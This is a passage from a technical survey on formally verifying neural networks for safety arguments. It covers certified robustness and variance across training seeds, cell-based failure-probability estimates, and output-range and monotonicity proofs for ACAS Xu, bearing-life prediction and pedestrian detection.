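L_ver comes from interval bounds on the worst case in the ball, which are usually too pessimistic, while L_adv comes from the worst input a quick search finds, which is usually too optimistic because the search may miss something worse. Raising α tends to make the network easier to verify but less accurate on unaltered images. Kaulen and colleagues note that networks from certified training generally do far worse on unaltered images than conventionally trained ones, so a developer may have to give up accuracy on such images to obtain the proofs.

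Kaulen and colleagues found that progress at larger radii has stalled. At 8/255, plain interval training, the oldest method in their comparison, reaches 35.35 percent certified accuracy when properly tuned. A much newer method reaches 35.27 percent, with about three points more standard accuracy. Published figures are also somewhat inflated, because researchers in this field commonly tune their training settings on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results were almost always worse. Before using certified accuracy as an estimate for new images, an assessor should ask which images the developers used for tuning.

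### Differences between training runs

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as a network's initial weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, asked how much these choices affect what a verifier can prove. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, differing only in the seed, and stopped training each one when it reached 99.4 percent accuracy. They did the same for frost detection in Mars photographs from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, with a threshold of 84 percent. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 test images for each network, allowing five minutes per query.

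| Dataset | Radius | Mean share proved robust | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images. The MNIST networks had nearly the same accuracy, but a verifier could prove robustness for most images on some of them and for few on others.

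The MNIST result is slightly less surprising given that the mean score falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the radius. A small difference in the radius that a network tolerates therefore produces a large difference in its score. Very roughly, a spread of 29 points corresponds to a spread of 0.001 in tolerated radius. Reporting the largest provable radius for each image would give a more stable measure than a pass rate at one radius.

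Le and Cao surveyed eleven papers on certified robustness and found that none reported confidence intervals and that the largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points. They consider such improvements unconvincing because their own standard deviations reach 11.8 and 28.9 points.

This goes too far, because the ten networks were trained in the ordinary way, while several of the eleven papers study certified training, which behaves differently. Kaulen and colleagues retrained their networks with three seeds and found a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 points. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) reports a mean of 35.06 percent and a standard deviation of 0.29 points over four runs of one method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Certified training also works at much larger radii. The same paper reports 98.43 percent certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius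 of 0.1, about fourteen times the radius at which Le and Cao's networks averaged 54.3 percent.

If a developer uses ordinary training, retraining with the same data, design and settings can destroy most of the robustness evidence without changing the accuracy figures. The proofs apply to only one set of weights, so the developer has to repeat them after every retraining.

Le and Cao call it unsound for a developer to train ten networks and keep the one with the most proofs, because this treats the random seed as a setting to tune after seeing the results. To test whether networks that score well on some images also score well on others, they split the 100 images into two halves and correlated the networks' scores on them. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966 at every radius. On the Mars images it fell as low as 0.311, although that figure is uncertain because it comes from only ten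 networks and 50 images in each half.

A robustness proof about a network is valid however the developer chose the network. But if the developer used a set of images to choose it, its certified accuracy on those images is likely to overstate its certified accuracy on new ones. The developer can solve this by choosing the network on one set of images and reporting its certified accuracy on another.

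### The case against pointwise robustness

Some safety engineers doubt that any of this belongs in a safety argument. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, use the name "pointwise robustness" and find it unclear what claim such an analysis could support, or what assurance it would give, if any. Both worked at Adelard when they wrote this guidance, which the University of York publishes. It draws on TIGARS, a project about gaps in the assurance of autonomous road vehicles. They give three reasons:

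- It is difficult to define meaningful regions and manipulations.
- The neighbourhoods that researchers use are arbitrary and conservative.
- Nobody can list all the points near which the answer ought to stay the same, because nobody can predict all future inputs.

People who build verifiers concede much of this. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen write that the set of "relevant" balls has no formal characterisation, so researchers use a test set instead, which gives no guarantee for balls around unseen inputs.

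For a road vehicle's camera, the objection is hard to answer. No hazard analysis leads to a radius of 2/255, and the MNIST distances show that new images can fall entirely outside the proved regions. All three reasons are weaker, however, when a network has few inputs and each has a physical unit. Khlaaf and Ryan themselves call the *Reluplex* technique promising for well-specified traditional systems, and ACAS Xu is such a system.

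### Where local proofs are useful

A local robustness proof is most useful for sensor noise with a firm limit. *Reluplex* reports a proof of robustness at one ACAS Xu point for a radius of 0.025. In physical units, this allows errors of about 1,500 feet in distance, 9 degrees in each angle, and 27 to 30 feet per second in each speed. If the aircraft are in exactly that situation and the sensors never err by more than these amounts, the network gives the same advisory as it would with perfect measurements. The radius need not be arbitrary, because a sensor's specification can support the limit. It would be better to give each input its own limit, since a sensor may measure distance far better than angle.

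The aircraft will almost never be in exactly that situation, so one proof is only a spot check. The same point has a counterexample at a radius of 0.05, but this need not be a fault, because that box spans 36 degrees in each angle and the right advisory may change somewhere inside it. Every useful classifier has boundaries between its answers and cannot be robust at inputs very close to them.

Camera noise seldom has a firm limit. Suppose that each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of half a brightness level. Each value then has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of being off by more than two levels, so about 18 percent of images contain at least one such value and lie outside the 2/255 ball. If the standard deviation is one full level, practically every image lies outside. The proof does not apply to images outside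 the ball, though the network may still classify them correctly.

Sometimes stability is itself the requirement, which shortens the step from property to requirement considerably. Collins Aerospace, an aviation supplier, contributed networks to the competition that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from a series of sensor readings. The output is a number, so robustness naturally means that the estimate moves by no more than some tolerance Δ:

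|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ Δ for every x′ in the region

The benchmark's robustness queries let 2 to 16 readings vary by 5 to 40 percent around a point from the test data. Maintenance planners could reasonably require that a few bad readings not change the estimate by hundreds of hours. A proof directly supports the claim that the component meets this requirement at the points tested, although a stable estimate could still be wrong.

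Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen defend local verification mainly as a way to compare networks. A developer choosing between two networks with similar accuracy has a reason to prefer the one with more robustness proofs, but the comparison is fair only if the verifier proves or disproves nearly every query. The number of proofs can depend heavily on the verifier. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* reports a CIFAR-10 network whose certified accuracy is 63.78 percent with branch and bound, 52.37 percent with linear bounds that take less compute, and zero with interval bounds alone.

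Timeouts can make a comparison between networks inconclusive, even with a strong verifier. The competition's benchmark includes a standard and a wider version of the CIFAR-10 network for radius 2/255. The verifier certified 66.04 percent accuracy for the standard version and 60.28 percent for the wider one, but it ran out of time on 14.33 percent of the wider version's images. The wider version's true robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 74.61 percent, which is higher than the standard version can reach.

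A counterexample can be more useful to a developer than a proof. In the competition's main track, which covers many properties besides robustness, α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. A deliberately minimal tool found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, so developers can get much of this benefit without an advanced verifier. A counterexample's importance for safety depends on how likely such an input is in operation.

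Counterexamples can also help explain a decision. De Palma and colleagues go through an image pixel by pixel, using a verifier to check whether the answer can change when that pixel varies along with those already allowed to vary. The pixel is irrelevant within the chosen radius if the verifier proves that the answer cannot change, and it matters if the verifier finds a counterexample. A timeout leaves the question open. On one MNIST digit, the pixels with counterexamples traced a recognisable change to the digit's shape. A reviewer could use the same method to check whether a sign classifier relies on the sign or on the background.

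### Wording the claim

What a reader concludes from a local robustness result depends on how an engineer words it. Both claims below are based on the competition's results for the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. The overstated claim presents a count of images as a degree of robustness, refers to camera noise instead of pixel distance, and omits the images on which the network or the verifier failed.

- **Overstated:** "Formal verification shows that the classifier is 66 percent robust to camera noise."
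- **Supported:** "For 6,604 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, α,β-CROWN reported a proof that this network, with these weights, gives the labelled class to every image that differs from the original by at most 2/255 in each colour value. Of the remaining images, the network misclassifies 1,646 without any change, 1,092 have a counterexample, and 658 were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each."

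## Estimating a failure probability from local proofs

A hazard analysis needs a figure for how often the network will be wrong in use. An engineer cannot get that figure just by proving robustness for 6,604 of 10,000 test images, but researchers, most of them at the University of Liverpool, have proposed a way to calculate it from many local results.

### The sum over cells

The goal is to estimate λ, the probability that the network misclassifies the next input it receives in operation. λ depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs in use, because a weakness contributes more to λ if inputs trigger it every day than if they trigger it once in ten years.

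In their 2020 safety framework, Zhao and colleagues sketched the idea on a line. Each robustness proof covers a short stretch of the line. If inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere, λ is at most the fraction of the line that no proof covers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, turned this sketch into a method with four steps:

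1. Divide the input space into cells, each small enough to have a single true label.
2. Estimate the probability pᵢ that an input in operation falls in cell i.
3. Verify or estimate uᵢ, the fraction of inputs in cell i that the network misclassifies.
4. Add up the results: λ = Σ pᵢuᵢ.

The formula is exact if every pᵢ and uᵢ is. With an upper limit for each uᵢ, it gives an upper bound on λ. Suppose that engineers have sorted the cells of some sign classifier into three groups:

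| Cells | Share of operation | Misclassified fraction | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct throughout | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Misclassified fraction known to be small | 0.015 | at most 0.001 | 0.000015 |
| Unexamined, counted as failing | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |
| **Bound** | | | **0.005015** |

Almost the whole bound comes from the unexamined cells. Proving every cell in the middle row would lower the bound only to 0.005, while proving half of the unexamined share would nearly halve it. Even 0.005 is large here, since a car that passes 100 signs an hour could misread one every two hours without exceeding it.

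### Evidence for a single cell

A proof gives u = 0 only if the verifier can handle a region as large as the cell. If it can't, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) suggests giving credit for the part of the cell that a smaller proof covers. This is useful with two inputs, where a proof at half the cell's radius covers a quarter of the cell, but not with the 784 inputs of an MNIST digit, where a proof at a third of the radius covers about 10⁻³⁷⁴ of the cell.

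The alternative is to test random points from each cell. If the network misclassifies a fraction u of a cell, the probability that n random points all miss that fraction is (1 − u)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/u, so 3,000 points without an error support u ≤ 0.001 at 95 percent confidence. To be 95 percent confident that this limit holds in all of 10,000 cells at once, an engineer would need about 12,200 error-free points in each. The points also have to follow the distribution of real inputs within the cell, which the Liverpool papers assume to be uniform.

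All the published case studies use sampling, so none of their estimates rests on a proof. Dong and colleagues estimated that about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the inputs in a ball of radius 0.3 around one MNIST image are misclassified. They used a sampling method for rare events, which calculates a very small probability by multiplying a chain of larger ones. AI2, an incomplete verifier, could not prove that the same ball contained no errors.

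Later methods combine features of both kinds of evidence. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, estimate the range of each unit in a network by sampling and pass these narrower ranges to a verifier. This resolves some competition queries that conventional verifiers do not, but with at least 99 percent confidence instead of a proof. Such results belong in the middle row of the table above. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses only formal methods to compute lower and upper bounds on probabilistic quantities, given a distribution for the inputs.

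### The case studies

The simplest case study uses a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, the rail division of Siemens, in which a network labels points in a square. The two closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers chose cells with sides of 0.004, giving a 250 × 250 grid. They estimated the profile with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps together. They took each cell's true label from the data points inside it. If a cell was empty, they used the label the network predicted most often at random points inside it.

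Images have far too many cells for this, so Dong and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image to a few numbers and can reconstruct an image from them. They used 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, estimated the profile in this compressed space, then sampled pixel noise in balls around the reconstructed images. They also tested adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it.

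| Classifier | Regions | Test error | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 62,500 cells | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 62,500 cells | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic points, dense | 250,000 cells | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 70,000 balls | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 70,000 balls | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 25,000 balls | 8.54% | 31.5% |
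| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 25,000 balls | 16.28% | 9.7% |

The last two columns should be close, because the method assumes that the data follow the operational profile, and in that case the error on fresh test data already estimates λ. But the cell-based figure is about 120 times lower than the test error in one row and nearly four times higher in another.

Dong and colleagues regard the difference as extra information. They think of reliability as generalisation multiplied by robustness, and an ordinary test set measures little of the robustness. But their balls allow far more noise than a working camera produces, since the CIFAR-10 radius of 0.1 lets every colour value move independently by 25 levels out of 255. The added information about robustness is therefore a weak reason to prefer their figure.

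The low estimates are more worrying for a safety argument. When an empty cell takes its label from the network, a cell that the network consistently gets wrong counts as correct. This probably explains much of the gap for the sparse points, where more cells are empty, and its much smaller size for the dense ones. On MNIST there are 70,000 balls, as many as the training and test images combined, so most of them probably surround images the network was trained on.

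The choice of regions also greatly affects the estimate. In the earlier paper, Zhao and colleagues examined the 170,000 most probable cells in the compressed space and estimated λ at 3.65 percent, 77 times the later figure, for an MNIST network with the same training and test errors as the ordinary one in the table.

The published confidence limits also have a problem. For the Siemens points, both papers report a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5 percent upper limit of 0.004899. Their formula for the limit is the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations, which gives about 0.0088. The published limit is right only if the figure labelled "variance" is a standard deviation.

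### How the safety argument uses the estimate

Dong and colleagues show the full route from a hazard to a network with a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment in a tank:

1. A structured hazard study finds that misclassifying an object could bring the vehicle too close to it.
2. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, connects the misclassification to the loss of safe distance.
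3. Working down the tree from a tolerable probability of that loss gives the largest tolerable λ.
4. The cell-based estimate supports the claim that λ is below this limit, at a stated confidence.

The method's assumptions appear in the argument as side-claims that somebody has to justify for each application. Only misclassifications that matter for safety count towards λ. The argument also depends on claims that the network locates objects accurately, detects them in time and keeps track of them, but Dong and colleagues leave these claims undeveloped.

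The demonstration has no top-level numerical target. The researchers suggest basing one on the safety record of human divers and remote operators, but note that historical data may be lacking. Even without a target, the estimates can be used to compare networks. On a physical robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign, adversarial training reduced the mean average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and the researchers concluded that such training can make a network less reliable overall.

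Zhao and colleagues propose strengthening the claim with experience in service. Suppose that assessors are 90 percent confident that λ is at most 0.005, with the other 10 percent covering doubts about the verifier, the labels and so on. They can then use conservative Bayesian inference to find the least favourable conclusion that any prior distribution consistent with this statement would give after a given number of failure-free uses. They don't have to specify a complete prior distribution, which might build in unjustified optimism.

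### Comparison with testing alone

An engineer could reach a bound of 0.005 without any proofs. The sampling formula for one cell also applies to the whole operational profile, so zero failures in n independent tests gives λ ≤ 3/n at 95 percent confidence. About 600 labelled inputs drawn from that profile would be enough if the network got them all right.

The claim that unexamined cells hold only 0.5 percent of operation also needs evidence. If the engineers estimate this share by recording n inputs and counting those outside the examined cells, the same rule applies. Even if none fall outside, they can conclude only that the share is at most 3/n. The cell method therefore cannot give a smaller upper bound on the failure probability than a failure-free test on the same recordings. Assuming that the operational profile is smooth may give a lower figure, but the safety argument then depends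 on that assumption.

The cells do have other advantages. The engineers don't have to label the recordings, because a proved cell needs only one label however many inputs fall in it. Proofs also remain valid when the profile changes. If the vehicle moves to a region where unexamined cells account for 2 percent of operation, the engineers can recalculate the bound as about 0.02 without rerunning the verifier.

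With few inputs, an even better option is a monitor that checks whether each input lies in a proved cell and hands over to a backup system if it does not. The 0.5 percent is then the share of inputs on which the backup takes over, and the safety argument must include evidence that the backup can handle those inputs.

In *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, Walker and Lomuscio (2024) try to combine proofs and tests in one formula. They start from a standard statistical bound, which adds a margin to the error measured on a test set, and reduce the margin according to the probability that an input falls in a proved region. They assume that this probability is known and report no experiments. The gain is modest. For a large test set and proofs covering 98 percent of operation, the margin shrinks by about 29 percent. The formula also needs correcting before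 anyone relies on it, because they treat test points in the proved region as adding nothing to the gap between true and measured error, although each of them adds the true error.

### Labels, profiles and camera frames

The assumption that each cell has one true label rests on the observation that, in standard image sets, images of different classes are usually much further apart than the radii used in robustness research, by a factor of three to seven according to work that Dong and colleagues cite. But the smallest distance between classes in a sample can only shrink as more data arrives, so a cell size chosen from existing data may turn out to be too large. The assumption fails for control tasks. In ACAS Xu, the right advisory changes from "weak left" to "clear of conflict" at a boundary with no gap around it, so every cell on that boundary contains two right answers. Counting such cells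 as failing keeps the bound valid but makes it looser.

Estimating the profile is even harder for images. Developers often collect equal numbers of each class, whereas a car may pass hundreds of speed-limit signs for every level crossing. Compressing each image to 8 or 16 numbers makes the calculation possible but discards detail that may affect the network. Unfamiliar conditions cause the most trouble, because a density fitted to past data gives them almost no weight. In the image studies, Dong and colleagues average only over balls around images they already have, so their sum omits the unexamined cells, which dominated the worked example. The result is an estimate for familiar images, not an upper bound on λ.

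A rough profile can still help developers find faults. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes focusing the search for counterexamples on inputs the system is likely to meet, so that developers do not spend effort on unrealistic ones.

The statistics also treat successive inputs as independent, but successive video frames are not. A camera running at 30 frames per second can record 600 frames of the same sign in 20 seconds, and reading them all correctly is closer to passing one test than 600. This dependence also affects what λ means in use. If the network misreads a sign in one frame, it will probably misread it in the next, so voting over several frames helps less than independence would suggest.

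Dong and colleagues respond by counting only the frame in which an object first becomes large enough to recognise. This makes λ a probability per object, which is closer to what analysts need for a hazard analysis. Failures on different objects can still be dependent, for example when fog along a road makes the component misread ten signs. In the 2020 framework, Zhao and colleagues say they believe such dependence has a negligible effect when failures are absent or rare, but they call for further study.

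### Bounding the error at every input

Collins Aerospace has taken an approach that needs no operational profile. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a method for networks that approximate a numerical function. The method divides the input space into regions and uses a verifier to try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point in each region. Where the proof fails, engineers sample or generate new data and divide the region further. Clavière reports using the method to verify a network that performs an avionics function.

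If the proofs cover every region, the error limit holds for any mixture of inputs in that space, without a confidence level. This is a stronger result than an average failure probability, but it needs stronger assumptions. The method is for low-dimensional, well-defined and bounded input spaces, so its results don't apply to inputs outside those bounds.

The proofs also require some knowledge of the correct output between data points. One way to supply it is a limit L on how fast the true function g can change. If engineers know g at the centre c of a region, and no point in the region is further than h from c, then for every x in the region:

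|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − g(c)| + L × h

The verifier can bound the first term on the right, since g(c) is a fixed number. Halving the width of the regions halves the second term but, with five inputs, multiplies the number of regions by 32. If the assumed L is too small, the proofs do not support the claimed error limit.

*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning* uses a verifier to measure how far independently trained networks agree over a range of inputs, so it doesn't need to know the correct outputs. It applies this method to several systems, including one that controls internet congestion. Disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong when only one answer can be right, but agreement is weaker evidence because networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

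## Output bounds and agreement with a reference over whole input regions

Clavière's method requires knowing the right output at many sample points. Engineers often lack that knowledge but can still say which outputs would be unacceptable. For example, they may not know how many hours a badly vibrating aircraft bearing has left, but they know that an estimate of 2,000 hours is wrong. A requirement that rules out such estimates applies to a whole range of operating conditions, so a verifier can check it without test points, and a proof covers inputs that no test set contains.

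### Ranges, forbidden actions and monotonicity

As a formula, an output-range bound with lower limit L and upper limit U is:

L ≤ f(x) ≤ U for every x in X

A network with several outputs needs a pair of limits for each. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, combines them into one quantity, where i runs over the outputs:

g(x) = maxᵢ max( fᵢ(x) − Uᵢ, Lᵢ − fᵢ(x) )

Every output stays within its limits if g is never above zero in the region, so the verifier needs only an upper bound on g. Ducoffe applies this method to surrogate models, which are networks that replace a slower or larger calculation.

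Other requirements forbid an action. The ACAS Xu networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, so a network never chooses action k if some other action always scores lower:

minⱼ≠ₖ fⱼ(x) < fₖ(x) for every x in X

The action that beats k may differ from one input to the next. Requiring action k is more demanding, because k must then beat all the others:

fₖ(x) < fⱼ(x) for every x in X and every j ≠ k

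Monotonicity concerns the direction in which an output moves. If input i measures wear, an estimate of remaining life should not rise when input i rises and everything else stays the same:

f(x′) ≤ f(x) for all x and x′ in X with x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every j ≠ i

This formula compares two runs of the same network. A verifier can check it by joining two copies of the network and determining whether f(x′) − f(x) can be positive, which doubles the number of units to analyse. The first version of the query language VNN-LIB could not express such a comparison. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, can do so, and that year's competition included 50 monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu networks.

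A monotonicity proof can greatly reduce the computation needed to bound a network's output range. If the output never rises when any input rises, its largest value over a box is at the corner where every input is lowest, and its smallest value is at the opposite corner. Two runs of the network then give the exact range. Monotonicity alone is a weak property, since a network that predicts 500 hours for every bearing also satisfies it.

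### The ten ACAS Xu properties

The ten properties that *Reluplex* tested in 2017 show what engineers can require of a network when its inputs have physical meanings. The first four apply to many of the 45 networks, and each of the other six applies to only one.

| | Situation | Requirement | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts |
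| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never has the highest score | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and closing | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 proofs |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 proofs |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proof |
| 6 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | Proof |
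| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | Counterexample |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Proof |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | Proof |

The regions differ enormously in size. The box for property 3 fills about one part in 40 million of a network's input space. Property 7 covers every distance, angle and speed. Such a broad statement would be useful in a safety argument, but *Reluplex* ran out of time on it.

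In each of the 35 counterexamples to property 2, the network gives "clear of conflict" the highest score although the intruder is far away and slow. A high score counts against an advisory, so the network ranks "clear of conflict" last and advises a turn that the aircraft probably doesn't need. Such a turn is more a nuisance to other traffic than a collision risk.

No analysis shows that the ten ACAS Xu properties together amount to collision avoidance. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) object in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* that the properties have no explicit link to the avoidance standard and are not enough to certify a system. Today they serve mainly as a benchmark. The 186 ACAS Xu queries in the 2026 competition match the first four properties applied to all 45 networks, plus one query for each of the other six properties.

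Engineers at Collins Aerospace and Boeing later used the same approach on a different avoidance network. Cofer (2023) reports in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the verifier Marabou confirmed one expectation, that the ownship always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. Marabou also showed that the ownship does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

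### Predicting the life of a bearing

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace tried region-based properties on an industrial network in a joint project, ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance). According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, and maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground. The Collins benchmark on remaining useful life covers the same application, and its networks have 400 to 800 inputs and between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters.

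*Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) formalises two requirements for the network, monotonicity and stability, where stability means a tolerance on small changes. The competition also includes "if-then" queries, which are output-range bounds that require the estimate to lie in a certain range if the readings lie in certain ranges.

The requirements are global, since a longer prediction for a more worn bearing would be wrong at any stage of its life. Checking them globally would mean comparing all pairs of inputs with hundreds of readings each. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, therefore replace each global property with local ones at the points of the test set. They encode these as linear constraints and use an existing verifier in two steps:

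1. Abstract interpretation, which over-approximates the network's outputs in the way that interval bounding does, tries to prove the property.
2. Simulation searches for an input that violates it.

A query stays undecided when the bounds are too loose for a proof and the simulation finds no violation. Kirov and colleagues conclude from their numerical results that the approach is applicable, but EASA lists the tools' scalability as a challenge that needs further development.

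The local property has also not yet been shown to be an adequate replacement for the global one. Suppose the estimate is 100 hours at a test point, falls to 60 with somewhat more wear, and climbs back to 90 with still more. The local property holds at the test point because both later values are below 100, but the estimate still rises by 30 hours as the bearing deteriorates. Kirov and colleagues leave to future work both the empirical evidence for this replacement and a mathematical bound on its error.

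The input region is also hard to specify. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* describes the common practice of taking the range of each input in the training data and allowing every combination of values. But sensor readings often depend on each other. If two readings from a bearing run from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, 81 percent of the square consists of combinations that never occur. A proof over the whole square is still valid, but a verifier may fail to find one, or may return a counterexample that no real bearing could produce.

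Liu addresses this by using the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every recorded point. Existing verifiers can work with such regions directly. However, the hull can exclude conditions missing from the data, which limits what the proof contributes to a safety argument. If one of two linked sensors sticks, for example, their readings drift apart and leave the hull, so the proof no longer applies once the fault develops. The argument then needs a monitor for inputs outside the hull or a separate proof for sensor failures.

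### When the next stage accepts any value in the range

An output-range bound supports a claim most directly when whatever uses the output reacts acceptably to every value within the bound. For an illustration, imagine a maintenance system that orders a replacement whenever the estimated life is below 100 hours. A verifier has proved that the estimate is at most 80 hours for every set of readings with vibration above a stated level. The argument is short:

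1. If vibration is above the level, the estimate is at most 80 hours.
2. If the estimate is below 100 hours, the system orders a replacement.
3. Therefore, if vibration is above the level, the system orders a replacement.

The argument does not require an accurate estimate, since a bearing with 70 hours left gets replaced whether the network predicts 80 hours or 5. The gap between 80 and 100 also leaves room for small numerical differences between the network the verifier analysed and the one in service. Bearing specialists still have to show that the vibration level is low enough to give warning before failure, and the argument does not cover bearings that fail without vibrating.

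Engineers can sometimes get the same guarantee without a proof. Ordinary code could order a replacement whenever vibration exceeds the level, whatever the network predicts, and code that caps the output at U guarantees the upper limit for every input. Such code is often the better choice when the requirement is this simple. A proof is more useful when the requirement involves many inputs at once, or when overriding the network could itself cause harm.

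Classifiers can have a range of acceptable answers as well. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, consider a robot that reads road signs. Over some region of altered images, a verifier finds that the score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3 and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4. The higher score wins and the ranges overlap, so the verifier cannot tell which sign the network will report. If every other sign scores below 2, however, the answer must be one of these two. With S as the set of acceptable answers, the condition is

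answers(X) ⊆ S, where S = {stop, yield}

This condition is easier to prove than a single correct answer, but the safety argument has to justify the choice of S. Reading "stop" as "yield" is harmless only if the robot responds safely to both, for instance by slowing down and stopping. Marzari and colleagues accept that an analyst's judgement shapes the grouping. A safety argument should base the grouping on how the planner that receives the answer behaves.

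### Enlarging a pedestrian's box

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) applies similar reasoning to a pedestrian detector whose output goes to a motion planner. The planner never drives into a predicted box, so any box that contains the whole pedestrian is acceptable, however oversized. The paper defines a detection as safe if the predicted box contains the labelled one.

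Intersection over union, the usual measure of accuracy, divides the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes by the total area they cover. It does not measure whether the predicted box covers the whole pedestrian. A predicted box that lies inside the label and fills 90 percent of it scores 0.9 but leaves part of the pedestrian exposed. A box that surrounds the label and has twice its area scores only 0.5, even though the planner will avoid the whole pedestrian.

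The paper's remedy leaves the network unchanged and adds a conservative post-processor, ordinary code that enlarges every predicted box. The width and height factors are the largest needed for any predicted box on the training data to cover its label, which in the paper's example are 1.9 and 1.2. The enlarged boxes have 2.28 times the original area, so the car will also treat a good deal of empty road as occupied.

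They first wrote an argument with two supporting claims, E1 and E2, then translated it into logic and tried to derive the goal with an interactive theorem prover. The derivation failed until they added two more:

| | Claim |
|---|---|
| E1 | Whatever holds for the network on all training images also holds throughout the operational design domain |
| E2 | On every training image, the enlarged box covers the label |
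| E3 | On every training image, the label covers the actual pedestrian |
| E4 | If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C |
| Goal | Throughout the operational design domain, the enlarged box covers the actual pedestrian |

E2, E3 and E4 together show that the enlarged box covers the pedestrian on every training image, and E1 extends this to operation. E4 is elementary geometry, but E3 is a real assumption about the people who drew the labels, and nobody had written it down before the translation. Cheng and colleagues point out that, given full confidence in E1 and E2, a common rule for combining confidence could have assigned 100 percent to the goal, even though the goal does not follow from those two alone. They conclude that such a figure is at best an upper limit on confidence in the goal.

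The weak point is E1, which Cheng and colleagues call extremely strong and use to keep the example simple. Taken literally, it cannot hold in practice. Every training image has the property that its predicted boxes are among those produced in training, so E1 would imply that the network never produces a new box on the road. The derivation needs only one consequence of E1, that no pedestrian in operation requires larger factors than those measured.

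Engineers can support a statistical version of that narrower claim. If n measured detections and the next one in operation come independently from the same distribution, the chance that the next one needs a larger width factor than all n is at most 1/(n + 1). Allowing for height as well doubles this bound, so 10,000 detections give a limit of about 1 in 5,000. The measurements would have to come from images that the network did not train on, because its boxes probably fit the training images better than new ones. The post-processor cannot correct for a pedestrian whom the network misses, because there is no box to enlarge.

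The theorem prover here checks the structure of the argument, not the network. E2 is a finite calculation on stored images and uses no neural network verifier. The exercise's contribution is to break a requirement about pedestrians into obligations that people can prove, measure or dispute separately.

### Agreement with a trusted table

Engineers can verify much more if an earlier system already defines the right answer for every input. In ACAS Xu, for example, the networks replace a table that aviation authorities have accepted. Pagetti (2022) calls this case the "simplest situation (surrogate model with golden truth)" in slides on a certification strategy for the system. Cofer notes that machine learning isn't strictly necessary for applications of this sort, and that engineers use it to save memory or computing time. A full reference is therefore available mostly where developers could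 do without the network by using more memory or computing time.

Damour and colleagues designed a hybrid controller that uses the networks where they agree with the table and the table's own entries elsewhere. It works as follows:

1. Engineers divide the input space into boxes whose corners are points of the table.
2. For each box, they collect the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
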